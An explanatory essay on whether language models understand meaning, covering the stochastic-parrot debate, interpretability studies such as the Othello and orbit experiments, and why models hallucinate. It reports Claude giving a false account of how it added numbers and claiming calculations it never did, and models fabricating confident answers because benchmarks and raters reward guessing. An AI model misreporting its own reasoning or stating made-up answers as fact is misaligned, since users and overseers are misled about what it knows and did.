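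Their examples show that meaning is more than reference, but it is less clear that a whole vocabulary could have meaning without reference. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" partly because they have encountered accordions and small insects, just as Harnad's learner understands "zebra" through horses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a similar difficulty for inferentialism, a close relative of conceptual role theory which holds that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it allows. Even on that theory, something has to connect seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and words to the actions that follow from them. A model trained on text alone has learned how its words lead to other words, and it is an open question how much it loses by lacking these connections to perception and action.

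### Text as an indirect record of the world

Piantadosi and Hill also dispute that a learner needs to see both sides of a relation. Astronomers were able to work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon and planets because gravity had produced those movements. Human concepts produced the text on the web, so a learner might work back from the text to the concepts in the same way. Piantadosi and Hill cite results on dynamical systems in which a single series of measurements over time was enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions. They use these results mainly to warn that intuition is a poor guide to what text can reveal.

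Railway timetables show the strength and the limit of this reply. Suppose an alien receives every railway timetable in France and nothing else. Travel times are a rough guide to distance, so it could draw a map with the stations in about the right positions relative to one another. The map might be upside down or mirror-reversed, and the alien wouldn't know that the dots were towns. But if someone told it where three stations were (not all in a straight line), it could work out roughly where the others were.

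Language models may need only a small grounded vocabulary to support a large one, as in Harnad's dictionaries. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study in which large models needed only a few examples connecting words to a simple world before they could map other words to it. They attribute this to the models already having the right relations between the words. The octopus argument still partly applies, because those few examples have to come from outside the text.

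A model's words might refer to things in the world even if the model has no senses of its own. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He could still talk about elms, because other people in his community could tell the two apart. Van Duijn and colleagues list a version of this argument among the replies to skeptics, suggesting that a model might inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. If so, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't find one. The argument is weakest in assuming that a model belongs to the community. Putnam intended to use "elm" as other English speakers do, and critics who deny that models have intentions will deny that a model can do this. Inherited reference also doesn't amount to much understanding, since Putnam by his own account knew very little about elms.

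### Images, action and bodies

The premise that models train only on expressions was roughly true of GPT-2, but today's leading chatbots also train on images and can identify a coconut in a photograph. Van Duijn and colleagues use "language model" loosely enough to cover systems that process images, computer code and commands for other software, and they devote part of a chapter to models that control robots.

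Bender and Koller wrote that if training data paired text with something outside it, a model might learn meaning to the extent that the data represented what speakers intended. Their octopus argument is therefore much weaker against a model trained on images. They also thought that a model trained on Java programs, without ever seeing what the programs did, would have no way to learn to run one. Developers now reward reasoning models when their code passes tests, so those models do receive information about what programs do. Training on images doesn't affect Searle's Chinese room argument, because he thought the signals from a camera were just more symbols.

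Some critics say that pictures aren't enough and that understanding requires a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that human intelligence depends on physical and practical skills that nobody can write down as rules. In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract ideas out of bodily ones, as when they *grasp* a point or feel *down*. A system that had never held anything might use "grasp" correctly and still lack the experience that gives the metaphor its meaning. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues made a more practical version of the argument in 2020. They said that nobody learns a language by listening to the radio, and that models would likewise need to perceive, act and deal with other people.

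The radio comparison is probably weak evidence about what a machine can learn from text, because a child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on. By the early teens, a child has heard something like 100 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth of the text in Llama 3's training data.

There is also evidence that people can understand actions their own bodies cannot perform. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments in which people born with absent or severely shortened arms recognized, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements about as efficiently as anyone else. This counts against the idea that understanding an action requires rehearsing it with one's own muscles. But the participants had bodies and had spent their lives among people, so the experiments can't show that a system could do without both.

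The same limit applies to a common argument from blindness. Blind people talk competently about color, and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, became a distinguished writer, so some researchers conclude that no particular sense is necessary for having concepts. In slides for a 2026 lecture, Bender objects to comparing language models with Deafblind people. She says the comparison demeans people by likening them, because of a disability, to something plainly not human, and that those who make it can't show that models have inner lives or relationships. She found the argument again in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. Even setting her objection aside, Keller's case shows only that people can form concepts without sight or hearing. It doesn't show that text is enough, because Keller learned her first words by touch, with water running over her hand.

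If understanding requires a body, engineers can try to supply one by connecting a model to a robot. The embodiment objection therefore applies to current chatbots, and possibly to training on text and pictures, but it doesn't show that no computer could understand.

### Testing the parrot with invented languages

Thought experiments can't show whether a model's output comes from the statistics of word forms. It is difficult to tell from ordinary text, because the most meaningful continuation is usually also the most familiar. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They described invented languages to models in plain English, with no examples of correct output, and designed the rules so that anyone following them would produce text unlike anything in a normal training set. They were testing what they call the strong stochastic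 parrot hypothesis, that superficial patterns such as which tokens tend to occur together can explain everything a model does.

They tested five configurations: GPT-4o, Qwen3 with its step-by-step "thinking" on, Qwen3 with it off, OLMo 2, and Llama 3 before any training to follow instructions. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each. To check whether the models had seen the tasks before, they searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. Only one string turned up, a handful of times and in unrelated contexts.

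The first family of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one condition, the model wrote a story of about 20 sentences with no list in the prompt. In another, the prompt listed the rare pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In the last, the prompt presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echo their prompts, the two prompts with the list should have had similar effects. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the list.

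| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English story requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3, basic | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The last two rows come from raw output, which can include stray English, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Four of the five configurations clearly distinguished between seeing the letter pairs and being told to use them, but Llama did not do so reliably.

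In the second family, the model had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version of the rule required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where neighboring verbs are usually related. All five configurations produced some double verbs, and all five paired verbs that were less similar in meaning under the stricter rule. They varied a good deal in how well they marked the verbs. A determined skeptic could answer that a request for randomness just makes odd words more likely, which would be a fairly shallow pattern.

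The translation tasks are harder to explain away. The model had to translate between two invented systems while obeying about 15 rules at once. Both systems used the same three tense endings, but with different meanings. For example, "-qw" marked the past in the first system and the future in the second, so a model that copied it would turn a past event into a future one. All five configurations came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but this is a weak test because copying fragments of the prompt would also produce some resemblance.

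A second translation task removed that possibility. It had about 17 rules, and the correct answer, written mostly in numbers and punctuation, shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Across the translation tasks, Qwen3 with thinking occasionally matched the answer key exactly. It is hard to see how a system could get every tense, family relationship and word order right in an unfamiliar notation just by knowing which tokens usually appear together.

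Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof of abstraction that depends on meaning. They say it is not evidence of understanding equivalent to a human's, and they don't claim to have shown reasoning. They looked only at outputs, so they can't say what the abstractions are or why a model fails.

They also think the result holds for models trained only to predict text, but their evidence for this is weaker. Llama was the only such model they tested, and it did worst. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that Bender and her co-authors coined "stochastic parrot" for models of that kind, when further training was still new. The study's evidence is therefore strongest against applying the phrase to later models.

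### The parrot thesis after the study

The study refutes the claim that surface statistics can explain everything language models write, but it doesn't answer the octopus argument. The invented languages were defined entirely in words. Translating "her mother's cat" into numbers and punctuation requires understanding possession and kinship but no experience of cats, so a clever enough octopus could do it. The conclusion again depends on the definition of meaning, since the translation shows a grasp of meaning if meaning is conceptual role but not if it has to reach beyond language.

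A more cautious version of the thesis is also still defensible. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Margaret Mitchell (2026), who co-authored the original paper, says the phrase "stochastic parrot" was meant to name a mistake in logic. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that a fluent model must be intelligent. Mitchell is right that this doesn't follow, and nothing in the study by Zimmerman and colleagues suggests that it does. They designed their tasks because fluent output doesn't reveal how a model produced it.

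Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 article, where she calls language models machines for generating synthetic media. She argues that "AI" does not name a coherent set of technologies, and that the field's founders assumed without grounds that learning and intelligence were computable. An unfounded assumption can still be true, so she does not claim that no computer could be intelligent. She also says that the systems people call AI are separate and built for particular purposes. This describes a chess program or a protein model well, but it is less true of a chatbot that translates, writes code and describes photographs.

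In September 2026 she and Timnit Gebru, another of the original co-authors, published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* in MIT Technology Review. They wrote that the summer's AI achievements in hacking and mathematics were less than they seemed, and that talk of models "running wild" lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. How new the mathematics was is a separate question from whether the models know what their words mean.

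The octopus argument is no longer enough by itself to show that chatbots have no access to meaning. Bender and Koller were writing about systems that learn from form alone, and they accepted that other kinds of data might change the conclusion. A critic who makes the same claim about a chatbot trained on images and on the results of running code needs a further premise. The most likely one is already in the 2021 paper, which is that words have meaning only when someone intends to communicate with them, and that a model is not someone. That premise would rule out understanding in a model whatever its training data contained, and no translation test could count as evidence against the premise.

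## Is there anything inside a model besides word statistics?

Bender and her co-authors also said that a language model writes without any representation of the world. Researchers can check this by looking inside a network, whatever they think about intentions. Some prominent AI researchers think the training task alone makes the claim implausible.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument that predicting text well requires understanding it. In a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that a model has to have followed the story to predict that next word. Geoffrey Hinton made much the same point on *60 Minutes* that October. He said that chatbots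 do just predict the next word, but that doing so well requires understanding the sentences that came before.

The argument also works for less dramatic predictions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. A text might use the bridge's name, call it "San Francisco's most famous landmark" or refer to it in Chinese. The words that come next depend mostly on the bridge, not on the phrase used for it. A network that treats these phrases as referring to the same thing can apply what it learned from one to the others, so training favors doing this.

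### What prediction rewards and what training produces

The argument shows that understanding would help a model predict text, but not that training produces understanding. Someone who had read hundreds of detective novels but only skimmed this one could still make a decent guess at the culprit, who is rarely the first suspect and is usually introduced early on.

Solving the crime also does little to lower a model's average penalty in training. The penalty on the culprit's name is ln 8, or about 2.08, if the model gives eight suspects equal probability, and about 0.11 if it has worked out the answer and gives it a probability of 0.9. That is a difference of almost 2 on one token, but in a novel of 100,000 tokens it lowers the average penalty by only about 0.00002. Training may well use the network's limited capacity for something that lowers the penalty more often. Sutskever's argument is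 most convincing for a model that predicts almost perfectly, and no existing model does.

Skeptics make the opposite mistake when they infer a simple mechanism from a simple training task, as Keller and Eisenmann argued. Natural selection, for example, favors only reproductive success, but it produced organs as complex as the eye.

The term "word statistics" is only informative if it means surface patterns, such as how often one word follows another. In a looser sense, everything a network learns from text is statistics, including how to add. A table of word-sequence counts would be too incomplete to work well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, and Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens could contain at most a tiny fraction of them. A more serious skeptic would say that a network has a large collection of shallow shortcuts. The alternative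 is that it computes something about the situation a text describes and uses the result to choose its words.

### How researchers look inside a network

Researchers call the numbers in a network's vectors, at any layer, its activations. A researcher who suspects that these numbers contain a particular piece of information can train a probe, a small separate program that tries to read it off. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

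score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe learns w and b from labeled examples. A positive score means that the property is present. If the probe also works on new examples, the information is in the activations, and in a fairly accessible form.

Probes can mislead in two ways. A powerful probe may compute the information itself instead of finding it in the network, so researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison. The network may also contain information that it doesn't use. The temperature of a car's exhaust is a clue to how hard the engine is working, but warming the exhaust pipe won't make the car go faster. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different result, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

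Circuit tracing is more exploratory than probing, which can find only what the researcher thought to look for. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. To deal with this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The substitute imitates the original using 30 million "features", few of which are active at any time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced which features strengthen which others on the way to an answer, then tested the resulting diagram by intervening in the original model.

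A 2024 Anthropic experiment showed that changing a feature can change a model's answers. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works.

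### The Othello experiment

The best-known test of whether a network can form a model of something it has never seen used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color several times during a game, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

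Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers didn't give it the rules or tell it there was a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

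They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

The researchers next edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different board, for example with a white disc changed to black. If the network was using this internal board, its predictions should switch to moves that were legal in the edited position. They counted the illegal moves among its top predictions and the legal moves it missed, both judged by the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68 per position to 0.12. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average was 0.06, so the network can't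 have been relying on similar positions from its training.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network instead recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This makes sense because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. They could also change a disc's owner just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, with 0.10 errors per position.

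But they also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and did so more often as the board filled up. It seems to have used a shortcut late in the game, when a large share of the empty squares are legal moves anyway. Even then, editing its internal board still changed its predictions, so it was probably using both the board and the shortcut.

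*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended this result beyond one small network. It tested several language models and found that they formed similar internal representations of the board despite their different designs.

The Othello experiment refutes the claim that training on sequences can produce only surface statistics, but it doesn't show how often training produces more than that. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and nothing is hidden or uncertain. The network also trained on 20 million examples of this single activity, whereas a chatbot learns about most activities from far fewer.

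### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Commercial models are much harder to study, but researchers have traced some short calculations in them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. The researchers found that the model uses two computational paths at the same time, rather than recalling a memorized sum or adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, as children do at school.

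One route estimates the size of the answer by adding something in the high thirties to something near sixty, which gives about 92. The other route finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92. The estimate can therefore be off by almost five in either direction without causing a mistake.

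When someone asks the model how it got 95, it says that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Nothing in training required the two to agree. A model's description of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what happened inside it. When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. This doesn't show that the model understands nothing, because people also give confident and mistaken accounts of how they reached a judgment.

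In other cases, the steps inside the model were closer to the reasoning one would hope for. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A model that only repeats word patterns could have learned this from a similar sentence. Inside this model, however, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had a direct association between Dallas and Austin, so it was using this shortcut alongside two-step reasoning.

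A system that produces one token at a time can prepare for a word several tokens ahead. Researchers showed this with a rhyming couplet, in which they had expected the model to improvise. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

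### Rules and bags of heuristics

Claude adds numbers using a mixture of rough and exact tricks, and other research suggests that this is common. In a 2024 paper, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many parts of the network each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and make answers that fit that pattern more likely. No single part does the addition. The model gives the correct answer because that number fits more of the patterns than any other.

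The patterns also apply to sums that were not in the training data, so this isn't memorization. But it also isn't the general schoolbook method, which works for numbers of any length. A collection of ranges and remainders is reliable only for the sizes of number it developed for.

Networks can also find a compact rule. In another 2023 study, Nanda and different colleagues trained a very small network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting one full turn of the clock leaves 13. The network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the sums it had seen right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

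Beckmann and Queloz explain what the network had learned. It turned each number into an angle on a circle, and it added two numbers by combining their angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w is 2πk/113, where k is the whole number of times the angle goes around the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. The network then gave each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Adding 113 brings the angle back to the same point on the circle, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder.

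With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network added up the scores for five values. The table shows how this works for 55 + 71, using two values of k chosen for illustration.

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 78 | −0.89 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

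The researchers switched off everything except this mechanism to follow its development separately from the memorized sums, and found that it had formed gradually before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when training removed the memorized answers, because the researchers had added a penalty for large weights and storing those answers incurred a high penalty. The models of Morris and colleagues also began to generalize when they no longer had room to memorize. A commercial language model has far more to learn and no comparable pressure to find a single neat method for addition, which may be why Claude has several untidy ones.

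### Orbits without gravity

The strongest evidence on the skeptical side comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets without that law, because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for things that Kepler's rules don't cover.

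They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions, 20 billion tokens in all. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training it further to predict the force on each planet. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs few examples to work out the forces in an unfamiliar solar system, so the researchers showed the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

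They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law behind its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times.

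Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. It may instead have had no law at all, since a program that has to produce a formula will fit one even to noise. Either way, the network predicted almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity, which is the gap in Sutskever's argument.

They also gave a smaller test to three commercial reasoning models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, but the force values weren't labeled as forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. Any of these models could have produced Newton's law on request, but they didn't apply it here. Newer models have replaced all three and might do better.

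Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They trained networks on small sets of arbitrary labels, where two games always had the same label if they led to the same board. A network that relied on the board should then give matching labels to new games that lead to the same board. The transformer did no better than an untrained one. When the researchers trained one of the other networks to reconstruct the board, its version often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves, as if the network had kept only enough of the board to determine those moves.

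This is compatible with the earlier Othello results, which showed that a network represents the board internally and uses that representation to choose moves. But it shows that the network doesn't automatically use the representation for other tasks. Training on Othello games did, however, raise the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when the new task was to say which color had more discs and there were plenty of examples.

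### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) reported that part of the orbit result was due to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network started training with no information about which intervals were close together and had to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. A network that can't measure distance accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on the square of distance.

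Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space, so they added noise to the training data, which taught the networks to correct for errors. With the noise added, what a network learned depended on how much of the past it was given. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the activations, with 1 meaning a perfect reading.

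| Positions the network can see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long view of the past, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it, like Kepler. With only two positions, it computed the force, like Newton. Some simple physics explains the difference. If a planet was at position r₀ and is now at r₁, its next position is approximately

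r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²,

where a is its acceleration and Δt is the time between observations. The first two terms just continue the motion in a straight line. All that remains for the network to work out is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. By limiting the network to two positions, the researchers left it little choice but to find something like Newton's law.

So transformers can represent gravity, and the 2025 failure was not caused by a limit of this type of network. But people who already knew the answer chose the restriction that led to it. The study also used probes but no interventions, so it shows that the force is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

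The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than those that computed forces, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. This complicates the detective-novel argument, since in this case the pressure to predict well favored describing the path over modeling its cause.

### Levels of understanding

These results are hard to sum up as a yes or a no. Beckmann and Queloz instead propose three levels of understanding. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish the levels by what a network connects.

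| Level | What the network connects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Dallas and Texas; the Othello board |
| Principled understanding | Many separate facts, through a rule that produces them all | Addition modulo 113 |

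The Dallas example closely resembles their example that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, though they don't use it themselves. Othello is a harder case at the same level because the network has to update the board after every move.

Claude adds by a method between recalling memorized facts and applying a principle. The part that finds the last digit follows a rule that is correct for all whole numbers, but the part that estimates the sum is only a useful approximation.

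Beckmann and Queloz don't discuss the orbit studies, but their levels help show what was missing. Vafa's network predicted positions without any sign of the principle behind them. Liu's ellipse-fitting networks had a principle of a kind, since a few numbers determined the whole path. But that principle was about the shapes of orbits, and it would fail if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse, while Newton's law would still apply.

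The framework depends on its definition of understanding. A defender of the Chinese room argument could accept every experimental result and still reply that mechanism, however organized, is not understanding. But the claim that a model contains only surface statistics is false under any definition, because researchers have found other things inside models and changed the output by editing them.

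A weaker form of the skeptical view survives, and Beckmann and Queloz accept much of it. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorized passages, shallow shortcuts and general rules contribute to the same answer at the same time. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues partly separated these by removing the parts of a model that mattered only for a few particular inputs. The model then became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained mostly intact.

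When mechanisms inside a model produce different answers, the better mechanism doesn't always determine the output. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the form of a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. But other parts of the model respond to how plausible the statements sound, and these can override the circuit. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit. People make the same kind of mistake, although they can often notice it and correct themselves. A test that used only sensible examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because both mechanisms would give the same answer.

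## Why do models that solve hard problems fail easy ones and state falsehoods?

By late 2026, language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but leading models still made things up and sometimes miscounted the mugs in a picture. This combination is less surprising if a model is a mixture of general rules, shortcuts and stored passages, but critics and defenders draw very different conclusions from it. Kaku's complaint was about falsehood, and he thought a human had to supply the truth.

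### Why models guess

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the cause is the training task. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen the date can't work it out. It can still learn that a date usually follows the words "was born on". Its lowest expected penalty, ln 365 or about 5.9, comes from spreading its probability evenly over the 365 dates. If it instead gave 99% of its probability to "I don't know" and split the rest among the dates, the penalty would be about 10.5 whenever the text continued with a date, as such texts nearly always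 do. With the even spread, the program that draws the next token picks one of the 365 dates, almost certainly a wrong one. This would happen even if every sentence in the training data were true.

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing writing with judging. Suppose someone mixes true statements and plausible errors in equal numbers, and sorts them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a certain threshold. Then, apart from some correction terms that are usually small,

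error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

For facts that follow no pattern and that the model has never seen, it can sort true statements from false ones no better than by tossing a coin, so it missorts half of them and nearly everything it writes about such facts is false. By the researchers' estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a basic model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier studies that similarly found that models invent more about a subject the rarer it is in their training data.

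One of the correction terms measures calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. Training on prediction pushes a model toward calibration. OpenAI found that the basic version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that reinforcement learning made it less so. Calibration counts against Kaku's claim that a chatbot can't tell true from false, since a calibrated model's probabilities contain a good deal of information about which answers are likely to be true. But the model may still state an unlikely answer as confidently as a likely one.

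Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose developers want it to score well should therefore always guess, as a student should on such an exam. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

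They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The table shows the average score for a guess, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty |
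|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training on their preferences can reward a model for making up a plausible answer instead of admitting uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim, made by some researchers, that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would make a poor chatbot. However, their result implies that a basic model that never made errors would have to be poorly calibrated.

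### How often leading models guess now

The firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. Its first version had 6,000 questions in subjects such as law, health and engineering, hard enough that only a specialist would be likely to know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them that it is better to decline than to be wrong. The "hallucination rate" is

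wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 25% (10 of 40), but it gave false answers to only 10% of all the questions. The rates reported here are from the fall of 2026.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
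|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The first four figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the last two are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI employed three of the four researchers who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, so the company evidently already knew why models guess when, more than a year later, it released the model with the highest rate in the table.

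A model with a high rate can still know a lot. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the rate and the score imply that Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong. Someone who can check the answers might reasonably prefer Claude, but Gemini is much safer for someone who can't.

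Earlier rates were higher. GPT-5's was 81% in November 2025, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These older figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or revised some questions in October. Rates also haven't fallen steadily, since GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

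Gemini 4 Argon's result is hard to reconcile with Kaku's description. It got 48% of the questions right and only about 2% wrong, so when it gave a definite answer, it was right about 96% of the time. A system with no information about which of its answers were true couldn't have chosen so well which questions to decline. Developers decide how strongly to discourage guessing, so Kaku was right that people have a part in this, but they didn't mark the questions that Argon couldn't answer.

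### What automatic checks change

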